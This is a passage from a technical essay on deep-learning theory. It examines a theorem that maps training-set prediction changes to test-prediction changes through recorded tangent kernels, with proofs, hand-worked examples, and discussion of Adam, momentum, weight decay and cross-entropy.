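| P(t,s) | solves dP/dt = −B K_SS P with P(s,s) = I | the output gradient at s into the output gradient at t |
| D | integral of K_SS(τ) P(τ,s) from s to T | the output gradient at s into (minus) the training displacement |
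| G | integral of K_QS(τ) P(τ,s) from s to T | the output gradient at s into (minus) the test displacement |
| W | integral of P(τ,s)ᵀ K_SS(τ) P(τ,s) from s to T | the output gradient at s into the fall in training loss |

D and G differ only in which kernel block stands in front of the propagator. The dissipation matrix W works as a quadratic form: the loss falls by $g(s)^\top W g(s)$ over the window. For any vector h, because $K_{SS} = J_S J_S^\top$,

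$$h^\top W h = \int_s^T \bigl\lVert J_S(\tau)^\top P(\tau,s)\,h \bigr\rVert^2 d\tau.$$

Up to sign, the vector inside the norm is the parameter velocity that the output gradient P(τ,s)h would cause at time τ. So $h^\top W h$ is zero only if an output gradient that began as h would never have moved the parameters.

### The proof

Suppose first that Wh = 0. Then the integral above is zero, so $J_S^\top P h = 0$ at almost every moment. Both $K_{SS}Ph = J_S(J_S^\top P h)$ and $K_{QS}Ph = J_Q(J_S^\top P h)$ are then zero as well, and integrating them gives Dh = 0 and Gh = 0. This is the argument about cancelling residuals from a single instant, now applied to a whole window, and it works for any convex, twice differentiable loss. (Litman and Guo call these directions the reservoir and use them to explain why fitted label noise can be harmless.)

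To rule out round trips we need the converse: if Dh = 0, then Wh = 0. This is where the squared loss comes in. Its curvature B is constant, so we can take it outside the integral that defines D. From the equation for the propagator, $K_{SS}P = -B^{-1}\,dP/d\tau$, and therefore

$$D = \int_s^T K_{SS}\,P\,d\tau = -B^{-1}\int_s^T \frac{dP}{d\tau}\,d\tau = B^{-1}\bigl(I - P(T,s)\bigr).$$

The proof first uses the squared loss when it moves B⁻¹ out of the integral. For the logistic loss or cross-entropy, B changes with the predictions, so B⁻¹ has to stay inside, and the test displacement can then include a remainder that the window operator does not capture.

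With the squared loss as defined earlier, B is the identity, so D = I − P(T,s). If Dh = 0, then P(T,s)h = h: the residual pattern h has come back to exactly where it began. Now follow its length along the way. Since dP/dτ = −K_SS P,

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\,\tfrac12\lVert P h\rVert^2 = -(Ph)^\top K_{SS}\,(Ph),$$

and integrating from s to T gives

$$h^\top W h = \tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert P(T,s)\,h\rVert^2.$$

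The right-hand side is zero because P(T,s)h = h. So $h^\top W h = 0$, and since W has no negative eigenvalues, Wh = 0. We already know that this implies Gh = 0.

Under the squared loss, the residual vector can only get shorter, and it does so whenever the parameters move. If it returns to its starting value, the parameters can't have moved, so no test prediction can have changed either.

The same reasoning applies to the run itself under any loss, because the training loss cannot fall and then return to its starting value. But for the proof, the reasoning must hold for every vector h that D sends to zero, including patterns that never occurred in the run. For those patterns, the recorded kernels act like a linear system, and constant curvature guarantees that some quantity in it always shrinks.

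The rest is the elimination step from before. Since G vanishes wherever D does, $G = G D^{+} D$, and

$$U_Q(T) - U_Q(s) = -G\,g(s) = -G D^{+} D\,g(s) = A(s,T)\,\bigl(U_S(T) - U_S(s)\bigr), \qquad A(s,T) = G D^{+}.$$

Litman and Guo state the result with "no kernel-stability or asymptotic hypothesis", so the kernel can change by any amount, and the network can have any width and the window any length. They also assume nothing about where the data come from. They do assume that the predictions have continuous second derivatives in the parameters, which ReLU networks violate because a ReLU's output has a kink at zero. The proof needs only that the chain rule holds along the run and that the recorded kernels are integrable.

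The theorem also covers any loss of the form $\tfrac12 (U_S - y)^\top B\,(U_S - y)$ with a fixed positive definite B, such as a squared loss that weights some examples more than others. The proof is the same, except that we measure the length of h with $B^{-1}$.

If $K_{SS}$ changes continuously and is invertible at some moment in the window, it acts on every non-zero pattern, so $D$ is invertible and $A(s,T) = G\,(I - P(T,s))^{-1}$. Otherwise, the formula determines the operator only on displacements that the recorded kernels could have produced, and the pseudoinverse makes it zero on displacements orthogonal to these.

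### A two-stage run by hand

Let there be two training points and one test point, and let the run have two stages of one time unit each.

- In stage one, $K_{SS}$ is diagonal with entries 1.386 and 0.693 (the logarithms of 4 and 2). It divides the first residual by 4 and the second by 2. The test prediction follows the first training point alone, so A(t) = (1, 0).
- In stage two, all four entries of $K_{SS}$ are 0.347. This halves the average of the two residuals and leaves their difference alone. The test prediction moves by the sum of the two training movements, so A(t) = (1, 1).

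The two training kernels do not commute. The propagator of the whole run is the product of the two stages, with stage two on the left:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac34 & -\tfrac14 \\ -\tfrac14 & \tfrac34 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{3}{16} & -\tfrac18 \\ -\tfrac1{16} & \tfrac38 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = I - P = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{13}{16} & \tfrac18 \\ \tfrac1{16} & \tfrac58 \end{pmatrix}.$$

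G is a row with two entries. Stage one contributes (3/4, 0). Stage two acts on residuals that stage one has already reduced, and contributes (1/8, 1/4). So G = (7/8, 1/4), and

$$A(s,T) = G\,D^{-1} = \bigl(\tfrac{17}{16},\ \tfrac{3}{16}\bigr).$$

If all predictions start at zero and the labels are (1, 0), the training predictions after stage one are (0.75, 0) and the test prediction is 0.75. In stage two both training predictions rise by 0.0625, so the test prediction rises by 0.125 to 0.875. Applying the operator to the final training predictions, (13/16, 1/16), gives the same value, 17/16 × 13/16 + 3/16 × 1/16 = 0.875.

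If we train on the labels (0, 1) with the same kernels, the training predictions end at (0.125, 0.625) and the test prediction at 0.25. The same operator gives 17/16 × 1/8 + 3/16 × 5/8 = 0.25. The operators for the individual stages would have given 0.125 and 0.75.

The same matrix therefore works for every starting residual that we pass through the recorded kernels, which division alone would not establish. However, if we had trained a real network on the labels (0, 1), it would have produced different kernels and therefore a different operator.

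The first entry of A(s,T) is 17/16, although the first entry of A(t) was 1 in both stages. In general, the window operator is still an average of the instantaneous ones,

$$A(s,T) = \int_s^T A(t)\,M(t)\,dt, \qquad M(t) = K_{SS}(t)\,P(t,s)\,D^{+},$$

but the weights M(t) are now matrices. They add up to the identity when D is invertible, and individual weights can mix one training point's movement with another's. That is why an entry of the result can fall outside the range of the entries that went into it.

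### Three checks on the formula

When the kernel is constant, the propagator is $e^{-K_{SS}(T-s)}$. Integrating gives $D = I - e^{-K_{SS}(T-s)}$ and $G = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{+}\,(I - e^{-K_{SS}(T-s)})$. The common factor cancels, as it did for linear models, and leaves $A = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{+}$.

Over a very short window, the propagator stays close to the identity, so D is close to $(T-s)\,K_{SS}(s)$ and G is close to $(T-s)\,K_{QS}(s)$. If $K_{SS}(s)$ is invertible, the window operator approaches the instantaneous operator A(s) as T approaches s.

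If a test point is also a training point, its row of $K_{QS}$ equals its row of $K_{SS}$ at all times, so its row of $G$ equals its row of $D$. Its row of $A(s,T)$ is then the matching row of $DD^{+}$, which returns that training point's own displacement.

### The experiment

Litman and Guo illustrate the theorem with one training run. They measure the kernel's relative change, $\lVert K_{SS}(t) - K_{SS}(0)\rVert / \lVert K_{SS}(0)\rVert$, where the norm is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. This ratio peaks at 4.8 and settles at 2.4, while in the fixed-kernel regime it stays close to zero. At the peak, the kernel's largest eigenvalue must be between 3.8 and 5.8 times its initial value. Applying the window operator to the observed training displacement gives a test displacement that has a correlation of 0.991 with the true one and a relative error of 0.165.

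According to the caption, the predictor holds exactly, but its relative error is 16.5 per cent. If D and G came from the exact kernels of a run that met the theorem's conditions, the only error would come from rounding and would be far smaller.

The correlation and the relative error are at least consistent with each other. Suppose the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true displacements, and the relative error is the length of their difference divided by the length of the true displacement. A correlation of 0.991 then implies a relative error of at least $\sqrt{1 - 0.991^2} = 0.134$. So most of the error comes from the predicted direction, and uniformly rescaling the prediction would not have removed it.

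Several ordinary causes could produce an error of this size. Training takes finite steps, which the theorem does not cover. The integrals for D and G need the kernels at every moment, but a program can only evaluate them at some checkpoints. Computing the pseudoinverse of D requires choosing which small singular values to treat as zero. The run may also have used minibatches, momentum or a loss other than the squared loss. Litman and Guo don't explain the error or give the run's architecture, dataset, loss or step size, so readers can't tell which of these causes produced it. Repeating the run with smaller steps and more checkpoints would help identify the cause, because the error should then shrink toward zero if training is full-batch with the squared loss.

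The theorem follows from the chain rule and linear algebra, so the experiment can't count for or against it. The experiment measures how closely one practical calculation of A(s,T) came to the exact one, and 0.165 is a modest result.

Litman and Guo also do not report how well the operator of the initial kernel, $K_{QS}(0)K_{SS}(0)^{+}$, would have predicted the same test displacement. This matters because a kernel that moves by 4.8 times its initial size need not have a very different operator. For example, the kernel of the network f(x) = abx moves by 99 times its initial size while its operator stays at 2. If the initial operator had done much worse, the run would be a good demonstration of what the theorem adds, even with the 16.5 per cent error, but if it had done nearly as well, the run would show little of this.

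### Replications and replies

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no revised version of the paper, no replication of this experiment and no published reply to the coupling theorem.

The closest thing to an outside check is *eNTK eigenvalue spectrum*, a reading note on Litman's May 2026 blog post, which presented the theory before the preprint came out. The note independently derives the propagator, G and W, and the result that G vanishes wherever W does. This covers the half of the proof that holds for any loss. The note does not define D or discuss the coupling theorem. Its interactive demonstration trains a small ReLU network on noisy one-dimensional data and shows how the eigenvalues of $K_{SS}$ change, but it does not predict test displacements.

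In a Hacker News discussion of the same blog post, *A Theory of Deep Learning*, one commenter complained that the theory redescribes what deep networks do "without actually explaining why anything happens", and asked what a practitioner could adjust as a result. The complaint is about the whole theory, but it partly applies to the window operator, because calculating A(s,T) requires the kernels from the entire window, including its last moment.

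## What does this exactness leave undetermined?

A(s,T) depends on the kernels up to the end of the run, so anyone who can calculate it for a test point already has the final network and can evaluate the network at that point. The window operator therefore doesn't help forecast the run that produced it. It also doesn't generally carry over to cases where it would help, such as a run with other labels, a longer run, or another network with the same training curve.

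### Some matrix fits every single run

Let $p$ be the training displacement of a run and $q$ the test displacement. If $p$ is not zero, then

$$\frac{q\,p^\top}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\;p = q,$$

so the matrix $qp^\top/\lVert p\rVert^2$ turns the training displacement into the test displacement. Such a matrix exists for any loss and any optimizer. It would exist even if $q$ came from an unrelated model. With n training outputs, each row of a coupling operator has n entries and a single run puts only one equation on them, so for n > 1 infinitely many matrices fit.

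The theorem therefore has to establish more than the existence of a matrix. Litman and Guo's matrix $GD^{+}$ is built from the recorded kernels, and it gives the correct test displacement for every output gradient we could apply those kernels to from time s. Any other predictor that does this, linear or not, must agree with $GD^{+}$ on the training displacements that the recorded kernels can produce.

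In the two-stage run with labels (1, 0), the training displacement was (13/16, 1/16) and the test displacement was 0.875. The matrix $qp^\top/\lVert p\rVert^2$ is (1.071, 0.082) and the window operator is (1.063, 0.188), and both map that training displacement to 0.875. If the starting residual for the labels (0, 1) is instead sent through the same kernels, the test displacement is 0.25. The window operator gives this value, but the other matrix gives 0.185.

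Sending another residual through the recorded kernels is not equivalent to training on other labels, because that training would produce different kernels. Amir points out that the recorded coefficients "need not coincide with those of a second training trajectory" that starts from that residual. The two procedures are equivalent only when the kernel is constant.

### Other labels and other starting points

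*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) uses the three-parameter network f(x) = a(w·x), which has a single hidden neuron, as a minimal model of feature learning. If all parameters have the same learning rate, its kernel for two inputs x and x′ is a²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′). Changes in a only rescale the first term, while changes in w can rescale the second term and, if w changes direction, also alter its pattern across inputs.

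Let the training input be (1, 0) and the test input (1, 1), and start at a = 1, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1. The training prediction is aw₁, which doesn't depend on w₂, so w₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1. The test prediction, a(w₁ + w₂), therefore always equals the training prediction plus a, and the operator depends on how much a changes.

Gradient flow gives $da/dt = -w_1 g$ and $dw_1/dt = -a\,g$. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by w₁ shows that a² and w₁² change at the same rate, so a² − w₁² keeps its starting value of 1. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) works out the case of a product of two scalars, where this conserved difference is enough to predict which minimum the flow reaches. It is also enough in our example, because only one pair with a positive satisfies both aw₁ = y and a² − w₁² = 1.

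- With the label 1.414 (the square root of 2), training ends at a = 1.414 and w₁ = 1. The test prediction goes from 1 to 2.828, and the operator is 1.828/1.414 = 1.293.
- With the label −1.414, training ends at a = 1.414 and w₁ = −1. The test prediction goes from 1 to 0, and the operator is 1/1.414 = 0.707.

In both runs a grows by 0.414 because the product aw₁ has to grow in magnitude. This raises the test prediction by 0.414, which adds to the rest of its change in the run with the positive label and opposes it in the other run.

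The initial kernel has $K_{SS} = K_{QS} = 1$, so its operator is 1 for both labels. It gives final test predictions of 2.414 for the positive label and −0.414 for the negative label, each too low by 0.414. Applying the exact operator from the positive-label run to the negative-label run gives −0.828 where the true value is 0, which is twice the initial kernel's error. An operator that is exact for one run can therefore predict a different run less accurately than the approximate operator available before training.

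This network's operator stays between 0.70 and 1.30 for all labels, and it reaches these extremes at labels of about −2.06 and 2.06. For much larger labels it returns toward 1, because a grows only like the square root of the label.

The starting parameters also matter, even when they give the same starting function. All three sets of starting parameters in this table compute f(x) = x₂, have an initial operator of 1, and are trained on the label 1.414.

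| Start (a; w₁, w₂) | Final a | Test displacement | Operator for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2; 0, 0.5) | 2.109 | 1.469 | 1.039 |
| (1; 0, 1) | 1.414 | 1.828 | 1.293 |
| (0.5; 0, 2) | 1.243 | 2.900 | 2.051 |

Kunin and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how fast each layer learns. When a is large and w is small, w changes the most and a hardly moves. When a is small and w is large, a changes much more than in the previous case. In our network w₂ multiplies any change in a, so the test prediction moves about twice as far as in the first row. All three cases have the same starting function and the same initial operator at this test point.

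### Other windows

The operator also changes during a single run. In the run with the label 1.414, when w₁ reaches 0.5, a is 1.118 and the training prediction is 0.559. The operator is 1.211 from the start of the run to that point, 1.346 over the rest of the run, and 1.293 over the whole run. The whole-run value is the average of the other two, weighted by how far the training prediction moved in each part. The instantaneous operator starts at 1, peaks at 1.354 and ends at 1.333.

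With a single training output, the label and the length of the window affect the operator only through how far the training prediction moves. A run with the label 1.414 that stops at a prediction of 0.559 has the same operator as a run that trains to the end on the label 0.559, because both follow the same curve in parameter space. With several training outputs, the labels also affect which curve the parameters follow, so runs that reach the same training predictions can have different operators.

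Combining windows is harder too when there are several outputs. Amir gives the rule. If a run goes from s to r and then from r to T, with matrices $P_1, G_1$ for the earlier window and $P_2, G_2$ for the later one, then the propagator for both together is $P_2P_1$ and the test matrix is $G_1 + G_2P_1$. Under the squared loss (with B the identity and the inverse existing) the window operators $A_1$ and $A_2$ therefore combine as

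$$A(s,T) = \bigl[A_1(I - P_1) + A_2(I - P_2)P_1\bigr]\,(I - P_2P_1)^{-1}.$$

In the two-stage run, this turns (1, 0) and (1, 1) into the (17/16, 3/16) we found earlier. The operators of the parts aren't enough to calculate the operator of the whole, which also depends on how much of the residual was left for the later stage. If stage one had lasted until both residuals were zero, the operator of the whole would have been (1, 0), however the kernels changed afterwards.

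### The training curve does not reveal the operator

Observing everything about the training set (its predictions, losses, Jacobians and $K_{SS}$) at every moment doesn't determine the operator for a test point, even when the labels, the start and the window are fixed. Litman and Guo prove this with a short construction.

Take a network F, a run that moves its parameters from w(0) to w(T), and an input z* outside the training set. Define a second network

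$$\tilde F(w,z) = F(w,z) + \psi(z)\,\varphi(w).$$

Suppose one network's output equals another's plus an extra term ψ(z)φ(w), where ψ and φ are infinitely smooth. Both ψ and its slope are zero at every training input, but ψ(z*) is not zero, and φ takes different values at w(0) and w(T). The extra term is zero at the training inputs for all w, so the two networks have the same training predictions and the same derivatives of those predictions with respect to the parameters. Gradient flow from the same start therefore moves both along the same path, with identical training losses and identical $K_{SS}$. However, their test displacements at z* differ by ψ(z*)[φ(w(T)) − φ(w(0))], which is not zero.

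We can change the single-neuron network's operator without changing its training by adding the term $c\,a\,x_2^2$, where c is a constant. At the training input (1, 0) the term and its derivatives are zero, so training on the label 1.414 still ends at a = 1.414 and w₁ = 1. At the test input (1, 1) the term equals ca, which grows by 0.414c during the run. The operator becomes 1.293 + 0.293c, which can take any value depending on c. For example, it is 4.22 when c = 10 and zero when c = −4.41.

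This does not contradict the coupling theorem. In the formula $A = GD^{+}$, D depends only on $K_{SS}$, which is the same for both networks, but G depends on $K_{QS}$, which can differ between them. The extra term adds cw₁ to $K_{QS}$. Since w₁ = 0 at the start, the two networks have identical kernels before training. Once training begins, their $K_{QS}$ values differ, and each network has its own exact operator. Litman and Guo write that the test displacement is "determined exactly by the training displacement", but this holds only if $K_{QS}$ is also known throughout training.

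They call the result "Smoothness is necessary" and use it to justify the smoothness assumptions in their later bounds. But both networks in the construction are infinitely smooth, so smoothness in that sense is not enough. A numerical limit on how quickly the network's behavior can change between a training input and a test input would help, and their Sobolev bound assumes one. In our example, a large c makes the network bend more sharply between (1, 0) and (1, 1), so such a limit would restrict c.

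Amir gives a related example in which the network stays the same and the test point changes. The model is linear, with two parameters and the training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $K_{SS}$ is the identity and the operator for a test input x is x itself. Given two opposite test inputs that both have a positive true label, the same training run can classify one correctly from the start and never classify the other correctly. Amir concludes that no function of the training loss, the parameter norm, the kernel's spectrum and similar training-side quantities can determine the effect on every test distribution.

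That is also true of constant kernels, but it is a weaker obstacle, because anyone who knows the test input and the model can calculate the operator before training. In Litman and Guo's construction, the training record doesn't contain the answer even though the test input is known.

### What an exact account of one run is good for

The best reply to these objections is that an exact account of a finished run is worth having even if it can't be used for forecasting. Older results of this kind include Domingos's theorem, from *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). Its kernel is the tangent kernel integrated along the path of the parameters, and its weights on the training examples are averages along the same path. The weights vary with the test input because they involve the tangent kernel between that input and each training example. *An Exact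 Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives a version that is exact for finite steps because it follows the path the model actually took. Both results describe a single run. Litman and Guo's matrices, G and D, have the advantage of containing only the kernels and the loss's curvature, not the residuals, so the same matrices work for any starting residual.

This exactness is useful for **attribution**, the question of which training examples caused a test prediction. The test displacement $-G\,g(s)$ is linear in the starting output gradient, so it splits exactly into one share per training example. It also splits into a part due to the correct labels and a part due to label errors. Litman and Guo compare this with classical influence functions, which use the curvature of the loss at the final parameters to estimate the effect of removing an example, and so don't account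 for the training path. They describe their own version as exact even when the kernel changes a lot.

The decomposition is exact for the completed run, but it only approximates what retraining would do. In the single-neuron network with the label 1.414, raising the label by 0.01 should raise the final test prediction by 0.0129 according to the recorded kernels, but retraining raises it by 0.0133. If we halve the label, the recorded kernels give a test displacement of 0.914 and retraining gives 0.876. However small the change in the label, the forecast misses about 3 per cent of the change in the test prediction, because changing the label also changes the kernels. Amir notes more generally that the propagator is not the derivative of the training flow with respect to its starting value. These errors are only a few per cent, but the theorem does not guarantee that they stay small in a larger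 network.

The operators can also help with diagnosis. In the run with the label 1.414, the test prediction moved by 1.828, with 1.414 coming from the initial operator and 0.414 from the change in the kernel. Making the same comparison in a real network would show which test predictions depended on feature learning. Splitting the run into windows with Amir's rule would show when the change in the kernel had its effect.

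Finally, the recorded kernels give **bounds**. Litman and Guo prove that

$$\lVert U_Q(T) - U_Q(s)\rVert \le \sqrt{\lVert \Gamma\rVert}\,\sqrt{L(s) - L(T)}, \qquad \Gamma = (W^{+})^{1/2}\,G^\top G\,(W^{+})^{1/2},$$

where W is the dissipation matrix and the norm of Γ is its largest eigenvalue. In the two-stage run the constant $\sqrt{\lVert\Gamma\rVert}$ is 1.302. For the labels (1, 0) the loss falls by 0.480, so the test prediction can move by at most 0.903, and it moves by 0.875. For the residual of the labels (0, 1) sent through the same kernels, the loss falls by 0.422 and the bound is 0.846, but the movement is only 0.25. The bound covers the worst starting residual, so it can be tight for one and loose for another. It also needs $K_{QS}$, and it limits only the size of the movement, not its direction.

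Amir proves a cruder version in which the constant is the square root of the time integral of the test Jacobian's squared norm. This constant is easier to calculate because it doesn't involve G or W, but it keeps growing after the predictions stop changing.

### In what sense is the operator fixed?

If the tangent kernel is constant, the term "fixed operator" is fully accurate, because the same matrix, known from the start, applies to every set of labels, every window and every differentiable loss.

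If the kernel changes during training, the operator is fixed only for the recorded kernels. Under the squared loss, the same matrix applies to every residual we propagate through them, but we should expect a different matrix if we change the labels, the starting parameters or the stopping time.

Some networks behave like the constant-kernel case even though their kernels change. In the earlier network f(x) = a²x₁ + b²x₂, the operator stayed at 1/4 while the kernel grew fiftyfold, and the operator would have stayed at 1/4 for any other label. So the kernel can change, as long as the relation $K_{QS} = A\,K_{SS}$ holds throughout training with the same A in every run we compare.

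An exact fit within one run is not evidence that the relation holds, because the theorem guarantees the fit either way. The relevant test is whether the operator from one run predicts the test displacement in another.

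## What changes with other losses, finite steps, minibatches and Adam?

The coupling theorem assumes the squared loss and plain gradient descent on the full training set with infinitely small steps. Practitioners mostly train networks with cross-entropy, minibatches, finite steps and an optimizer such as Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size. How much these differences matter depends on whether the tangent kernel changes during training.

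### A fixed kernel tolerates almost any way of following the training gradients

Suppose the model is linear in its parameters, so that $J_S$ and $J_Q$ are constant. In one step of minibatch gradient descent, the parameters change by $-\eta_k J_S^\top \tilde g_k$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate of step k and $\tilde g_k$ is the output gradient with zeros for the examples outside the batch. After any number of steps the total change is

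$$w_N - w_0 = J_S^\top c, \qquad c = -\sum_k \eta_k\,\tilde g_k.$$

The model is linear, so the training predictions change by exactly $K_{SS}\,c$ and the test predictions by exactly $K_{QS}\,c$. As before, $K_{QS}\,c = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{+}K_{SS}\,c$, so the change in the test predictions is $A = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{+}$ times the change in the training predictions.

The proof holds for any $c$, so A doesn't depend on the learning rates, the order of the minibatches or the choice of loss. The same is true with momentum, which moves the parameters along a running sum of past gradients, because a sum of combinations of training vectors is another such combination.

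The operator A still maps training predictions to test predictions when training diverges. For example, the three-parameter model from earlier, with A = (1, −0.5) and labels (1, 0), diverges when trained from zero with a learning rate of 1. After the first three steps, its training predictions are (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (5, 4), and its test predictions are 1.5, 0 and 3. Each test prediction is still the first training prediction minus half the second.

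Minibatch order works the same way. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one example per step, visiting the first example before the second gives training predictions of (0.75, 0). The reverse order gives (1, 0.5). In both cases, the operator correctly gives a test prediction of 0.75.

Neural Tangents' *neural_tangents.predict.gradient_descent* computes such runs for a fixed kernel and a loss the user chooses, with or without momentum. It solves the differential equation for the predictions numerically because it has no closed formula to use, unlike the library's function for the squared loss. The documentation's example uses cross-entropy and a momentum of 0.9.

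### Adam changes the operator

Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, ignoring a tiny constant in the denominator, this ratio is 1 or −1 for every parameter with a non-zero gradient, so all these parameters move by the same amount.

In a linear model with two parameters, one training input (1, 0.1) and one test input (0, 1), gradient descent moves the parameters along (1, 0.1), so the operator is 0.1/1.01 = 0.099. Adam's first step moves them along (1, 1). This changes the training prediction by 1.1 learning rates and the test prediction by 1, so the operator is 1/1.1 = 0.909. With one training example, the gradient always points along (1, 0.1) or against it, so Adam keeps this ratio for the whole run. If both optimizers start at zero and fit the label 1 perfectly, the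 test prediction ends at 0.099 with gradient descent and 0.909 with Adam.

If the rescaling is a constant matrix M with no negative eigenvalues, a fixed operator still exists. The parameters change by $M J_S^\top c$, and the same elimination gives

$$A_M = J_Q M J_S^\top\,\bigl(J_S M J_S^\top\bigr)^{+}.$$

In the example, Adam's first step amounts to M = diag(1, 10) up to a common factor. The formula gives 1/1.1 = 0.909.

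Adam's rescaling is generally not constant, because it depends on the gradients and therefore on the labels. The effect is visible after a single step in the three-parameter model. The table gives the displacements from zero under the squared loss, in units of the learning rate.

| Labels | Adam's first step | Training displacement | Test displacement | Prediction of gradient descent's operator |
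|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2) | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No single matrix fits all three rows. The first two rows require the matrix (0.75, 0), which gives 0.75 for the third row instead of 1.5. So with Adam, the operator can depend on the labels even when the model is linear in its parameters.

### Weight decay can move a test prediction on its own

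Weight decay can change a test prediction without changing the training prediction. One example is a linear model with initial parameters (0, 1), a single training input (1, 0) with label 0, and a test input (0, 1). The training prediction starts at its label and stays there, but the test prediction equals the second parameter, which decays from 1 to 0. No matrix can map zero change in the training prediction to a nonzero change in the test prediction.

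The problem comes entirely from $w_\perp$, the part of the starting parameters at right angles to every training vector. The loss never acts on this part, so under gradient flow with decay rate $\beta$ it shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta t}$. The rest of the parameter change is a combination of training vectors, and therefore

$$U_Q(t) - U_Q(0) = A\,\bigl(U_S(t) - U_S(0)\bigr) - \bigl(1 - e^{-\beta t}\bigr)\,J_Q w_\perp.$$

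In a model that is linear from the outset, $J_Q w_\perp$ is the leftover of the starting function, which weight decay slowly removes.

If the parameters start at zero, $w_\perp$ is zero too, and Litman and Guo show that weight decay combines the filters of gradient flow and ridge regression. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the model has fitted the share

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-(\lambda+\beta)t}\bigr)$$

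of the labels at time t, and it ends at the ridge solution.

### Finite steps, minibatches and momentum when the kernel changes

When the model is not linear, a finite step changes each prediction by its sensitivities times the parameter change, plus an error of second order in the step. Litman and Guo add up these errors over a run of N steps with learning rate $\eta$:

$$U_Q(w_N) - U_Q(w_0) = -\eta\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} J_Q(w_k)\,M_k\,(\mu_k + \xi_k) + E_Q, \qquad \lVert E_Q\rVert \le \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\lVert w_{k+1} - w_k\rVert^2.$$

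Here $M_k$ is the optimizer's rescaling at step $k$, $\mu_k$ is the expected minibatch gradient, $\xi_k$ is the random deviation from it, and $\kappa$ bounds how fast $J_Q$ changes with the parameters. In a linear model $\kappa$ is zero, and so is the error. Otherwise, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps for the same training time but quarters each squared step length, so the bound halves.

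In the single-neuron network from the previous section, with the label 1.414, the test prediction moves by 1.828 under gradient flow. Under gradient descent it moves by 1.810 with a learning rate of 0.1 and by 1.819 with a learning rate of 0.05, so halving the learning rate halves the gap to gradient flow. The error $E_Q$ instead measures how far the test displacement is from the first-order sum along the steps actually taken. For a learning rate of 0.1 it is 0.027, below the bound of 0.075.

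Small steps alone don't guarantee the exact theorem for changing kernels, because its proof relies on the residual vector never getting longer. Minibatches can break this condition because a step on one example can push the prediction for another away from its label.

A rescaling M(t) that changes during training is less of a problem. With infinitely small steps, we can replace $K_{SS}$ and $K_{QS}$ by $J_S M J_S^\top$ and $J_Q M J_S^\top$ at every moment, and the proof for the squared loss still holds. To compute the resulting operator, we need a record of M(t) as well as of the kernels.

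Momentum is an intermediate case. In continuous time it gives the parameters a velocity v, which friction slows at a rate $\gamma$. Under the squared loss with residual r, the equations are

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\gamma v - J_S^\top r, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = J_S v.$$

The sum $\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$ falls at the rate $\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2$ for any recorded Jacobians. If the parameters start at rest and the residual later returns to its starting value, the sum cannot have fallen, so the parameters never moved and no test prediction changed. An exact operator therefore exists for every window that begins at the start of training.

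It can fail for a window that begins later. With momentum, a training prediction can overshoot its label and come back, passing through the same value twice. The net training displacement between those two moments is zero, but the test displacement may not be if the kernel has changed. Adam combines momentum with a changing rescaling, and neither argument applies to the combination.

### Why cross-entropy breaks the proof

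The proof requires constant curvature, but the curvature of the logistic loss is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. In the earlier logistic example, it falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.091 at time 10, and it approaches zero as the model becomes more confident.

With more than two classes, the curvature of cross-entropy is also zero in one direction from the start of training, because adding the same number to all of an example's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged. The curvature matrix therefore has no inverse.

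Plenk and colleagues handle part of this problem by using the fact that the training loss under gradient flow cannot exceed its starting value. This gives a lower bound on the predicted probability of each example's correct class, which keeps the model from becoming confidently wrong. The curvature can still vanish where the model is confidently right.

An artificial example shows what can go wrong. Suppose we have recorded the kernels and curvature of a run with two training points, and we send the output gradient (1, 0) through them. In the first two stages, the curvature is 1 and the test prediction follows the first training prediction. In the third, the curvature is 0 and the test prediction follows the second training prediction.

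| Stage | $K_{SS}$ | Output gradient at the end | Training displacement so far | Test displacement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all entries equal, until the mean gradient is zero | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| 2 | acts on the first point only, until its gradient is zero | (0, −0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | −1 |
| 3 | rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), for one time unit | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) | −0.5 |

The training predictions have returned to their starting values, but the test prediction has not. Without curvature, the output gradient in the third stage does not shrink as the training predictions move, so it can push them all the way back. If the curvature had stayed at 1, the third stage could have undone at most a fifth of the earlier movement, however long it lasted.

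### The remainder and its size

For a general convex loss, Litman and Guo choose the matrix that best predicts the test displacement from the training displacement, taking all output gradients into account. It is

$$A = G W^{+} D^\top \bigl(D W^{+} D^\top\bigr)^{+},$$

which equals $GD^{+}$ when the loss is quadratic. What this matrix misses is the remainder:

$$U_Q(T) - U_Q(s) = A\,\bigl(U_S(T) - U_S(s)\bigr) - R_\perp W^{1/2} g(s), \qquad R_\perp = G W^{+/2}\,\bigl(I - C^{+}C\bigr), \quad C = D W^{+/2}.$$

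Here $W^{+/2}$ is the square root of the pseudoinverse of W. The matrix $I - C^{+}C$ keeps only the patterns that make a round trip on the training set, so $R_\perp$ records what those patterns do to the test predictions. Since $g(s)^\top W g(s)$ is the fall in training loss,

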